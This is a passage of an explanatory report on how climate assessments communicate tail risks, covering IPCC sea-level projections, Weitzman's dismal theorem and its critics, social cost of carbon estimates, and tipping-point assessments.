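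In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), most of whom had worked on the IPCC chapter, explain how it quantified uncertainty in sea-level rise. The chapter authors drew up four probability distributions for each of two emissions scenarios. Two used results from groups of ice-sheet models, one used the ice-cliff model, and one used the estimates of Bamber and colleagues' expert panel. They then took the lowest 17th percentile and the highest 83rd percentile of the four. The range between these values is wider when the methods disagree more.

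The table shows the IPCC figures for very high emissions, in metres above the 1995–2014 average. Each range runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile.

| Basis | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Main projection (medium confidence) | 0.6–1.0 | 1.0–1.9 |
| With the ice-cliff model | 0.8–1.2 | 2.6–4.8 |
| With the expert panel | 0.7–1.6 | 1.2–2.9 |
| All combined (low confidence) | 0.6–1.6 | 1.0–4.8 |

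The top of the combined range comes from the expert panel for 2100 and from the ice-cliff model for 2150. Someone who rejects the ice-cliff mechanism therefore has good reason to doubt the figure of 4.8 metres by 2150, but not the 1.6 metres by 2100. The combined 5th–95th percentile range is wider, at 0.5–2.3 metres in 2100 and 0.9–5.4 metres in 2150.

For low emissions, the same method gives at most about 0.8 metres in 2100, compared with 0.6 metres in the main projection. There are no low-confidence figures for the scenarios in between, because too few researchers had studied them. Kopp and colleagues call this a notable limitation, since current policies point to emissions between the two, well below the very high scenario and significantly above the low one.

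The combined range is a probability statement in a limited sense, because each of the four distributions gives at most a 17% chance that the sea will rise more than 1.6 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. But all four distributions could be wrong, and the IPCC didn't call the range a likelihood because it had low confidence in the ice-cliff model and some of the processes behind the experts' estimates.

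The authors also identified signs that planners could monitor. At the rate of retreat cited in the IPCC chapter, Thwaites would reach deeper bedrock in about 30 years, and early signs of faster sea-level rise might appear within a few decades. For long-lived infrastructure, they estimated when sea-level rise would pass certain heights. Under very high emissions, it passes 1 metre between about 2100 and 2150 in the main projection. With the low-confidence processes included, it could pass 1 metre by about 2080 and 2 metres by about 2110.

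### What reached the Summary for Policymakers

The IPCC had reason to doubt that readers would take in a caveat. In 2013 it had warned beside its sea-level table that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that had used the 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. Four tried to allow for extra Antarctic ice, but only one cited the caveat as a reason. Four also misread the "likely" range as having a 90% probability. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* shows that the median projections hardly changed between the 2013 and 2021 reports. An important difference was the presentation of the high end, as the 2021 report put the low-confidence numbers in its main tables and figures.

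In the Summary for Policymakers, Allan and colleagues write that a sea level rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" cannot be ruled out under very high emissions, and label this low confidence. The figure that shows future sea level includes a dashed curve, which they call a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline. Kopp and colleagues report that this curve is the 83rd percentile of the combined range for very high emissions. It reaches 1.6 metres in 2100, which is less than "approaching 2 m" suggests. The underlying chapter describes the processes that would cause the rise, but the summary does not.

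The same figure has a panel for the year 2300, with a note that a rise of more than 15 metres cannot be ruled out under high emissions. That possibility depends on the ice-cliff model, which gives 9.5–16.2 metres. The other methods give 1.7–6.3 metres.

The summary gives no map or regional numbers for high warming. A headline statement lists warming substantially above the very likely range, along with ice-sheet collapse and abrupt changes in ocean circulation, among the outcomes that "cannot be ruled out". Allan and colleagues have high confidence that if warming exceeds its range, rainfall and other regional changes will exceed their own ranges too. They also have high confidence that low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes become more probable with warming. This second statement appears in the IPCC's *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment*, a list of edits that brought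 the chapters into line with the approved summary. In both cases "high confidence" applies to the relationship, though a hurried reader could easily think it applied to the outcomes themselves.

IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) describes the online approval session, in which about 300 delegates went through the summary over 11 meeting days. When delegates discussed climate sensitivity, someone suggested noting that values above 5°C cannot be ruled out. The authors added a definition of sensitivity and a comparison with the previous report but left that point out of the paragraph, so readers have to infer it from the later statement about high warming.

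The delegates also argued at length about the emissions scenarios, on which both storylines depend. India and Saudi Arabia objected to the scenarios' labels and socio-economic content. The delegates agreed to call the scenarios "illustrative" and to add a footnote stating that the IPCC is neutral on the assumptions behind them. Because of that neutrality, the sea-level storyline doesn't include the probability of very high emissions, though Kopp and colleagues consider them improbable. It also doesn't include the probability of rapid ice loss if those emissions occur.

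### How planners have used the high-end figures

In the United States, the storyline lowered the official worst case. After the IPCC report, a federal task force cut its highest scenario for global sea-level rise by 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2.0 metres, according to Kopp and colleagues. California's 2018 guidance had told planners with extremely little tolerance for risk to use an extreme scenario based on the 2.5-metre figure, and the state dropped that scenario in 2024. These changes may be reasonable, but the new federal maximum is lower than the IPCC's 95th percentile of 2.3 metres. A planner who treats 2.0 metres as the physical limit would make the same kind of mistake that readers made with the IPCC's table in 2007.

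The Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, used the IPCC report within months. In October 2021 it warned that the sea off the Dutch coast could rise by 1.2 metres by 2100 if emissions stayed high, and by 2 metres if Antarctic ice loss accelerated.

Such use of high-end scenarios is still uncommon. Daniella Hirschfeld and colleagues (2023) surveyed 253 coastal practitioners in 49 countries and found that 72% used sea-level projections. Among places with a standard set of projections, 53% planned around a single projection and only 13% considered a low-probability, high-end scenario. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know whether the IPCC's new presentation improves decisions.

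### Later evidence

The case for runaway ice-cliff collapse has weakened. Matthew Wise and colleagues (2017) found scars on the floor of Pine Island Bay that they attributed to icebergs from collapsing cliffs about 12,000 years ago. But Tamsin Edwards and colleagues (2019) showed that models could reproduce past high sea levels without such collapse.

In 2024 the glaciologist Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues put a more physically based rule for cliff collapse into three ice-sheet models and removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites. Cliff collapse did not drive the glacier further back this century in any of the models. The researchers then forced the glacier to retreat into deeper water, where its cliff would be taller. The ice thinned and flowed faster, which slowed the collapse and stabilised the cliff.

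That is substantial evidence against the single model behind the IPCC's highest figures for 2150 and 2300, but it covers only one part of Antarctica and doesn't mean Thwaites is safe. Daniel Goldberg, one of the researchers, said the glacier is likely to retreat unstably in the coming centuries, and that some of the processes that prevented cliff collapse can also lead to ice-sheet instability.

The figure for 2100 has held up better. In 2022 a team of scientists and coastal practitioners estimated a high-end sea-level rise of up to 1.6 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, the same as the IPCC's figure. They emphasised the timing of ice-shelf collapse, whereas earlier assessments had focused on instabilities.

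The evidence on high climate sensitivity is more divided. Vincent Cooper and colleagues (2024) re-examined the last ice age, when ice sheets made the climate respond unusually strongly. After correcting for this and adding other evidence, they estimated a sensitivity of 2.9°C, with a 90% range of 2.1–4.1°C. If they are right, a value above 5°C is much less likely than it is under the IPCC's range. James Hansen and colleagues (2023) also relied heavily on ice-age temperatures, but estimated 4.8 ± 1.2°C. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a value above 5°C is more than one in three.

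Satellite measurements are mainly useful for testing low estimates of climate sensitivity. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues (2025) found that models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C fail to reproduce the recent increase in how fast the Earth is gaining heat. This makes a low value harder to defend, but it isn't direct evidence for a value above 5°C. Hansen's estimate is well above most others, so the IPCC's "extremely unlikely" still seems a reasonable description of warming above its range, though a few serious scientists disagree.

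### Whether a vivid story misleads

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability because the added detail made the story easier to believe, even though a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

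Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) used this finding to criticize the IPCC's emissions storylines. They argued that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable to readers and makes it harder for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome. If a report gives no probability for a storyline, readers can still assume one, and it may be much too high.

The objection has less force against the sea-level storyline, because that storyline includes several routes to the same result. Disproving one of them, as Morlighem and colleagues may have done, removes only part of the danger. A reader who remembers only the collapsing cliffs could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the whole storyline once that mechanism is in doubt. The steep dashed curve in the summary may also make the outcome look real to readers, despite its "low-likelihood" label.

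Morgan and Keith preferred explicit probabilities, which for the ice sheets would mean using numbers the IPCC authors were unwilling to defend. The IPCC authors could still have stated what little they knew about the probabilities. Beside the warming maps, they could have written, "We judge the chance of exceeding this range to be below 5% for a given emissions scenario." For the sea, they could have written, "Each method we used gives at most a 17% chance of more than 1.6 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. We are not confident that any of them is right."

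## Weighing the tail: expected damages and fat-tailed distributions

A planner who knows there is a 5% chance of exceeding a range still doesn't know how far beyond it the outcome could be. In the opening example, the harm was always 1,000 units, so multiplying it by its probability gave the expected loss. Real disasters vary in size, and for some distributions the expected loss is infinite.

### Two tails with the same 5%

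Suppose experts agree that the best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C and that there is a 5% chance of a value above 5°C, which is close to the IPCC's view. One analyst represents this with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 3°C, with a standard deviation of 1.22°C so that 5% of the probability lies above 5°C. A sensitivity of 10°C is then 5.8 standard deviations above the centre, and the chance of exceeding it is about 4 in a billion.

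A second analyst keeps the 5% but assumes that probability above 5°C follows a power law with an exponent of 3:

P(*S* > *s*) = 0.05 × (5/*s*)³.

Each doubling of the threshold divides the probability by 2³, or 8, so the chance of more than 10°C is 0.05/8, or about 0.6%.

| Climate sensitivity above | Normal curve | Power law, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 5% | 5% |
| 6°C | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 8°C | 0.002% | 1.2% |
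| 10°C | 0.0000004% | 0.6% |

A report that gave only the best estimate and the 5% figure would be consistent with both curves, although they differ by a factor of about 1.5 million at 10°C. An exponent of 3 isn't extreme. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2011) fitted both kinds of curve to a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C, which gives the power law an exponent very close to 3. The chance of exceeding 10°C was 1.4% with the power law and 7 in 10 million with the normal curve.

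Feedbacks give a physical reason to expect a fat tail in climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, explains this with a simple model by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker. Without feedbacks, sensitivity would be about 1.2°C. Feedbacks such as melting ice, which exposes darker ground and water, raise it to 1.2/(1 − *f*), where *f* is their combined strength. Sensitivity is 3°C if *f* is 0.6, 6°C if it is 0.8, and 12°C if it is 0.9. A bell-shaped distribution for *f* therefore produces a long upper tail for sensitivity.

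For some other hazards, researchers have enough data to check whether the tail is fat. In *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, the best-fitting normal curve for damage from US hurricanes put 1% of storms above $31.1 billion. Three of the last 71 storms, about 4%, exceeded that. With a fat tail, the worst case so far is also a poor guide to the next record. A new record for storm damage can be far above the old one, whereas sprinters break the 100-metre record by hundredths of a second.

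How much a fat tail adds to expected damage depends on how quickly damage grows. Suppose that damage is proportional to warming raised to the power β, and that the probability of exceeding a given warming falls with exponent α. (For simplicity, treat sensitivity as the eventual warming, which is right for a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide.) The probability density is then proportional to *s*^(−α−1), and the expected damage from the tail is proportional to

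∫ *s*^β × *s*^(−α−1) d*s* = ∫ *s*^(β−α−1) d*s*,

taken from 5°C upwards. The integral is finite only if β is less than α. The table applies this to the power law above, with α = 3. It gives the expected damage from sensitivities over 5°C, as a multiple of the damage at 3°C, when the analyst ignores everything above a cut-off.

| Damage grows as | Cut-off 10°C | Cut-off 20°C | Cut-off 40°C | No cut-off |
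|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming² | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Warming³ | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.44 | Infinite |
| Warming⁴ | 1.16 | 3.47 | 8.10 | Infinite |

In the first row, the total converges as the cut-off rises, but a cut-off of 10°C misses half of it. In the second, each doubling of the cut-off adds another 0.48, so the total grows without limit. In the third, the choice of cut-off largely determines the total. With the normal curve, even damage that grows as the fourth power gives 0.59 at any cut-off from 10°C upwards.

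Damage measured in money has a limit, because nobody can lose more than everything they have. But economists usually want to measure welfare, and the formula they use most often sets no lower limit on it.

### The dismal theorem

An analyst can start with a thin-tailed bell curve and still end up with a fat tail, simply by admitting to not knowing how wide the curve is. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built what he called the "dismal theorem" on this result. The simplest version goes as follows:

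1. Set today's consumption at 1. Call consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, *C*, and let *y* be its natural logarithm. A large negative *y* means ruin.
2. Give people a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, U(*C*) = *C*^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures how strongly they dislike risk. An extra unit of consumption is then worth *C*^(−η), which equals exp(−η*y*). If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
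3. Ask how much people would give up today to provide one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is *d* × E[exp(−η*y*)], where *d* is a discount factor and E means the expected value.
4. If *y* follows a normal curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation *s*, this equals *d* × exp(−ημ + η²*s*²/2), which is finite.
5. Now suppose nobody knows *s*. Start with a prior belief that gives each value of *s* a weight proportional to *s*^(−*k*), and update it with *n* observations. Averaging over the possible values of *s* turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution. This looks much like a normal curve in the middle, but far out its density falls only as |*y*|^(−(*n*+*k*)).
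6. Put that distribution into step 3. As *y* becomes more negative, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially while the probability falls only as a power. The exponential always wins in the end, so the expected value is infinite for any finite number of observations.

With η = 2 and *n* + *k* = 10, the term that the analyst adds up far out in the tail is, leaving out constants, exp(2|*y*|)/|*y*|¹⁰. It shrinks until consumption has fallen to about 0.7% of today's level, then grows without limit. More data moves this turning point further into the tail but can't remove it. With *n* + *k* = 100, it comes when consumption is down to roughly 2 × 10⁻²² of today's level, which would leave each person some tens of thousands of atoms of food a day. The mathematics is correct, but the infinite result comes from consumption levels too low for anyone to survive.

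Weitzman knew this and set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He tied this minimum to a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life. If people would give up 1% of their consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, λ is 0.01/0.0001, or 100, which is close to estimates from studies of individuals. With η = 2, the minimum is then about 1% of today's consumption. For the end of civilisation, λ should presumably be higher, but nobody knows by how much. In the full theorem, the expected value in step 3 grows without limit as λ does, for any *n* and *k*.

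A simpler calculation shows how strongly the result depends on λ, which no one can measure. Weitzman considered a catastrophe that would end all life, with a probability of 0.5%. If λ is 1,000 and η is 2, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid it. In this case the share is *q*λ/(1 + *q*λ), where *q* is the probability, so with λ = 100 it drops to 33%.

### What follows for cost-benefit analysis

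Analysts often ignore outcomes less likely than some very small threshold. This does little harm when the tail is thin, but when it is fat they may be leaving out most of the expected damages. Weitzman argued that anyone who calculates the costs and benefits of climate policy from the middle of the distribution should have to explain why the tail doesn't matter. He also thought the tail could matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had argued about for years.

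The usual assumptions about damage are so mild that they make nearly any tail look harmless. In his 2011 article, Weitzman extended the damage formula of DICE, the best-known economic model of climate change, to 10°C of warming, although its author never intended it for such temperatures. The formula gave a loss of 19% of world output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year. Yet at 10°C of warming, much of humanity would live in places where heat could kill a healthy person within hours.

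In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013), Weitzman called the infinite result "absurd" and took it as evidence that something in the model was wrong. He also admitted that he had no good answer to why the probabilities should follow a power law. He still warned that results can depend heavily on assumptions about extremes, even after someone removes the infinity. He wrote explicitly that he was not claiming society should spend everything it has on climate change, and he did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis.

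He accepted that the argument might apply to a handful of other threats, including pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems. He thought climate change was more worrying than the rest, but called this "little more than raw intuition". Asteroids worried him less because the records of orbits and past impacts amount to a large number of observations (*n* in the theorem).

### Whether the conditions hold

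William Nordhaus of Yale University, who created DICE, argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) that Weitzman's theorem needs two special conditions. The first is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however improbable the impact was, and real societies don't behave like that. The second is that the distribution of consumption has a fat enough tail. Weitzman derived this tail by assuming that people learn about the climate only from a sample of observations, but most of what scientists know about climate sensitivity comes from physics.

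Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's figures. In 2009 Weitzman had averaged the upper 5% points of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got 7°C. After allowing for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils and other natural stores, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman himself called these estimates "unbelievably crude", and Nordhaus thought they were also biased. Averaging the 5% points gives a study with ten observations as much influence as one with ten thousand, although the larger study should almost completely determine the result. The proper method is to combine the underlying distributions first and then find the 5% point.

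To see how fat the tail of consumption might be, Nordhaus looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods studied, and by more than half in 1.1%. Wars and collapsing commodity prices caused many of the worst falls. The estimated tail exponent was between about 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the data. Taking 3 as typical, Nordhaus concluded that the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

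That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus measured the exponent from a cumulative curve, which makes the threshold 3, not 4. At his lowest estimate of the exponent, the threshold falls to 2.3, not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman used. The countries in the data could also trade with and borrow from countries that were still functioning, and their people could flee there. A global disaster would remove that help, so national histories may understate how far consumption could fall.

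Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to put an upper limit on warming. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue for a limit of about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. The climate's slow response can also limit warming. Millner points out that the climate takes longer to reach its final temperature when sensitivity is higher. In a simple model with this property, warming by any given year has a maximum, even if sensitivity has none. A fat tail for sensitivity therefore doesn't imply a fat tail for the temperature in 2100.

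But a limit on temperature limits the damage only if the damage formula is also mild. One study that Conte and Kelly describe found that people should pay 3–5% of consumption to eliminate climate damage, and that this hardly changed when the maximum warming was anywhere from 20°C to 50°C. It assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only a fifth of world output. Millner objects that under formulas like this, people would go on consuming at temperatures that boil blood. If consumption falls to zero at a temperature the world could reach, the infinity returns even without a fat tail.

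Robert Pindyck, who would rather not use the damage models at all, criticized the utility function. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2011), he argued that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to have unlimited value. If that value has an upper limit, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail. He also showed that a thin tail can justify spending more on cutting emissions than a fat one.

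A thin-tailed distribution can be more alarming than a fat-tailed one, as Weitzman's figures show. If greenhouse gases stabilised at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, his fat-tailed curve would give a 25% chance of at least 5°C of warming, while his thin-tailed normal curve would give 29%. A fat tail puts more probability on the most extreme outcomes and can leave less for those that are severe but less extreme. If 5°C is already close to the worst possible outcome, the thin-tailed curve is more alarming. The case for strong action therefore doesn't depend on proving that the tail is fat, and finding a thin tail doesn't show that the risk is small.

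Weitzman's reply to all such limits was that the result then depends on where the analyst puts them. In an example Conte and Kelly report, people should be willing to pay 10% of their consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level. If the floor is one ten-millionth of today's level, they should pay 99%. This difference may not matter for policy. In a 2017 version of DICE, running the world economy without carbon emissions cost 7.4% of output, so anyone willing to pay more than that should want zero emissions, whether the figure is 10%, 99% or infinity.

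### From the first unit to a whole policy

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange raised a different objection, which Larry Karp made independently. The theorem concerns the value of the first extra unit of future consumption. A person dying of thirst might give anything for the first glass of water and very little for the twentieth, so an infinite value for the first unit doesn't mean society should give up everything.

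A short calculation supports them. Suppose today's generation can set aside an amount *a* that the future is certain to receive. However bad the climate gets, people then will have at least *a*, so an extra unit will be worth no more to them than U′(*a*), its value to someone who consumes *a*. Today's generation has 1 − *a* left and should stop giving before that falls below *a*, so it should never give more than half.

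Millner accepts the algebra but rejects the assumption that consumption can be guaranteed for a year such as 2200. Cutting emissions makes the worst temperatures less likely, but a catastrophe could still happen and destroy whatever people had saved. When Millner models policy as a change in probabilities, expected welfare can again diverge. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption falls in inverse proportion to warming raised to the power γ. The loss of utility then grows as warming to the power γ(η − 1), and expected welfare is finite only if γ(η − 1) is less than the tail exponent. This is the same rule as in the damage table, with β equal to γ(η − 1).

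In the Roe and Baker model, the tail exponent is only 1. With DICE's value of 2 for the damage exponent γ, expected welfare is finite if risk aversion is below 1.5. With the value of 6.7 that Weitzman proposed in 2010, risk aversion has to be below about 1.15. Economists often use a risk aversion of 2, which exceeds both limits. If a policy could thin the tail enough to make expected welfare finite, society should make the policy at least that strict, but nobody knows how strict it would have to be.

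Millner thinks the critics of the utility function have the best case, and proposes replacing the standard formula with harmonic absolute risk aversion (HARA). HARA in effect adds a small constant ν to consumption, so that utility stays finite even when consumption is zero. In Millner's example with a very fat tail, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes above 1. A theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky shows that when utility is bounded, outcomes with a small enough probability can't change which of two policies is better.

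This removes the infinity, but someone must still choose ν, which amounts to deciding how bad the end of civilisation would be. Estimates from people's financial behaviour don't settle the choice, since some are far above 1 and others are negative. Asking the public is also difficult. Millner shows that even if every individual's utility has a floor, the total across society may not, because a tiny group of extremely cautious people can dominate the sum. The standard formula also leaves out the people who would die or never be born, because it uses only the average welfare of whoever is alive.

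Planners might also deal with the fat tail by waiting to learn more. Conte and Kelly describe a model in which planners watch temperatures, adjust their policy, and within a few decades learn enough to thin the tail considerably. Weitzman doubted that this would be quick enough. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, about 650 would remain after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization. Planners can adjust in time only if the warning comes well before the damage becomes unavoidable.

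### A test on economic models

The social cost of carbon is the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes, expressed in today's money. Governments use it to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost. To calculate it, analysts run a model thousands of times with different assumptions about the climate and the economy, then usually take the average. If the results have a tail exponent of 1 or less, the true average is infinite. The calculated average will still be finite, but it will tend to rise as the analyst adds more runs.

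*Testing the dismal theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) estimated the tail exponent of the social cost of carbon in three models the US government had used under President Obama, to see whether they supported the theorem. Two of the models didn't. The third did at low discount rates, under most methods of estimating the exponent. Other researchers' published estimates, taken together, gave the theorem qualified support.

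The low discount rate matters because the worst damage comes late, and a high rate shrinks it to almost nothing in the sum. However, the test examines models, which can produce only the catastrophes their builders included, so a thin tail in a model with a mild damage formula reveals little about the real climate. In the earlier *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, Anthoff and Tol calculated an optimal carbon tax of $120 per tonne of carbon for 2010, or about $33 per tonne of carbon dioxide, but they also found signs that the distribution of welfare had a tail fat enough to put the average behind that figure in doubt.

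### Tipping points and the social cost of carbon

Weitzman's 2013 paper reduces the matter to two possible futures, which makes it easy to see how a rare catastrophe raises the social cost of carbon. In the expected future, consumption is 1. In the catastrophic one, which has probability *p*, it is *c*. If risk aversion is 2, the social cost of carbon is proportional to

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*c*.

A catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% raises the social cost of carbon by about 10% if it would leave people with 1% of normal consumption. If it would leave them with 0.1%, the social cost of carbon doubles. The result depends as much on how far consumption would fall as on the probability of the catastrophe, and economists know very little about how far it would fall.

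*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner, 2021) tries to replace such invented catastrophes with real ones. It combines published models of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, the two great ice sheets and the Atlantic overturning circulation, in a single model with damage estimates for 180 countries. Together the tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, and there is roughly a 10% chance that they more than double it. A ministry that only adds 25% to its carbon price overlooks the risk of this larger increase.

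Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues (2022) replied that the estimated damages were far too small to be consistent with the science. Dietz and colleagues' results implied that tipping points would reduce consumption per person by about 1% at 3°C of warming and by only 1.4% at 6°C, yet climate scientists expect some of these events to transform whole regions. Dietz and colleagues answered that their estimates were informative, though probably a lower bound because they could include only effects that someone had already modelled.

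The critics are persuasive on the size of the damage, but at least one component of the 25% estimate may be too high. The largest contribution came from methane frozen in the seabed, and the IPCC judged in 2021 that these deposits were very unlikely to noticeably change the course of emissions this century. The 25% is best read as the effect of the tipping points that economists had modeled by 2021, counting only the damage those models included.

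Estimates of the social cost of carbon have generally been rising. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (Tol, 2021) found that the increase remained after allowing for inflation, the year of the emissions and the discount rate. Frances Moore and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and found a heavy upper tail. After they trimmed the extremes, the mean was $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When they adjusted for what experts thought the studies had left out or got wrong, the mean rose to $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874.

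The newest work mostly adds missing damages one at a time. Some economic models had shown a slight benefit from a weaker Atlantic overturning circulation, because it would cool parts of the rich north. Felix Schaumann and Eduardo Alastrué de Asenjo (2025) found that a weaker circulation would also take up less carbon dioxide, and that the resulting damage would roughly offset this benefit. Bernardo Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) found that including harm to the oceans, such as the loss of coral reefs and fisheries, nearly doubled the social cost of carbon. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, who estimate damage from swings in global rather than local temperature, put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 per tonne.

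None of these is a full estimate of the tail. Bilal and Känzig's figure is several times Moore and colleagues' mean, and the difference comes from how they measure the damage from ordinary warming, not from catastrophes. For now, disagreement about the middle of the distribution affects estimates of the social cost of carbon at least as much as the 25% adjustment for tipping points.

### Reporting a tail

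An assessor can avoid many of these difficulties by reporting probabilities and damages separately. For the example at the start of this section, they could write, "There is about a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 5°C. The chance that it exceeds 10°C could be anywhere from negligible to 0.6%, depending on the shape of the tail, which cannot be determined from the evidence." A separate passage would describe what is known about damage at each level of warming. Readers who distrust the damage estimates could still use the probabilities, and a finance ministry could apply its own view of how much worse 10°C is than 5°C.

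If the report also gives an expected damage, its authors should check how that figure changes as they move the cut-off. Nordhaus explains the test with earthquakes. Suppose a rule based on the worst earthquake in a hundred years keeps buildings 100 metres from a fault. Planners repeat the analysis for the worst in a thousand years, then ten thousand. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the tail. If it grows and then levels off, they need to include the tail. If it grows to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres with no sign of levelling off, no best distance exists, and the planners have to choose a cut-off openly and defend it.

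What the authors should report depends on which row of the damage table they use. If damage grows as the square of warming, they could publish the expected value of 0.42 and mention that half of it comes from sensitivities above 10°C. If damage grows as the third or fourth power, they should give the damage up to a stated cut-off and the probability of exceeding that cut-off, but no overall expected value.

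Readers should be especially wary of a single average from a simulation. Suppose many analysts each draw 1,000 values from the power-law curve, with damage growing as the fourth power. The chance of a sensitivity above 20°C is 0.08%, so 46% of the analysts will draw no value that high, and their averages will look stable. For the others, a single draw at 20°C raises the average of all 1,000 runs by about twice the damage at 3°C. Authors who publish such an average should also publish the share of it that comes from the worst 1% of runs.

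## Tipping points: the IPCC and the assessments made outside it

Economists who try to estimate the cost of tipping points need climate scientists to tell them which systems can tip and at what temperature. The IPCC's sixth assessment spread its answers across many chapters and seldom gave a threshold. Groups outside the IPCC have published temperature ranges for many of the systems that worry people most, and in October 2025 one group announced that the world's warm-water coral reefs were already crossing their threshold.

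### The same systems in four assessments

Most of the outside estimates build on *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), in which David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed more than 200 studies. They counted a system as able to tip if, beyond some level of warming, its changes would become self-sustaining and have large, widespread effects. For each of 16 systems, they gave a lowest, a best and a highest estimate of that level. The University of Exeter led two much longer Global Tipping Points Reports, in 2023 and 2025. In *Status of Earth system tipping points*, a chapter of the 2025 report, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues describe how its judgments differ from those of 2023.

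The table gives global warming relative to the pre-industrial level. Warming had reached about 1.4°C by 2025. The IPCC's coral figures come from its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the Atlantic judgment from its 2021 report, and the ice-sheet figures from its 2023 synthesis report.

| System | IPCC | 2022 review: best estimate (range) | 2023 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | Further decline of 70–90% at 1.5°C, over 99% at 2°C | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5); can tip, high confidence | Unchanged |
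| Greenland ice sheet | Almost complete loss over millennia at a sustained 2–3°C (limited evidence) | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 0.8–3.0°C; can tip, high confidence | 0.8–3.4°C; can tip, high confidence |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | As for Greenland | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 1.0–3.0°C; can tip, high confidence | Rating unchanged, with 0.5°C proposed as a precautionary limit |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Very likely to weaken; medium confidence in no abrupt collapse before 2100 | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | Threshold uncertain; can tip, medium confidence | Unchanged |

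The IPCC and the outside groups disagree less about the ice sheets than the table suggests. The IPCC described the warming that would eventually melt nearly all the ice, whereas the 2022 review estimated the warming at which the loss would start to sustain itself. The IPCC's 2–3°C falls within the outside ranges. But someone who read only the IPCC's sentence could easily conclude that the danger begins at 2°C, while a reader of the outside assessments would conclude that it begins at about 1°C, which the world has already passed.

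In the Atlantic row, "medium confidence" refers to two different judgments, which could both be correct. The IPCC has medium confidence that the circulation will not collapse this century, while Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues have medium confidence that it is a system that can tip. They explain that their ratings concern only whether a system could tip under plausible conditions over the coming centuries to millennia, not whether it will.

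### How the outside groups arrive at a threshold

*Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (edited by Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) had 160 authors from 87 institutions in 23 countries. That is not far short of the author team for an IPCC working group. Unlike IPCC reports, it gave governments no formal role and does not try to be neutral on policy. The president of that year's UN climate conference wrote the foreword, and the summary calls on governments to halve greenhouse gas emissions from 2010 levels by 2030.

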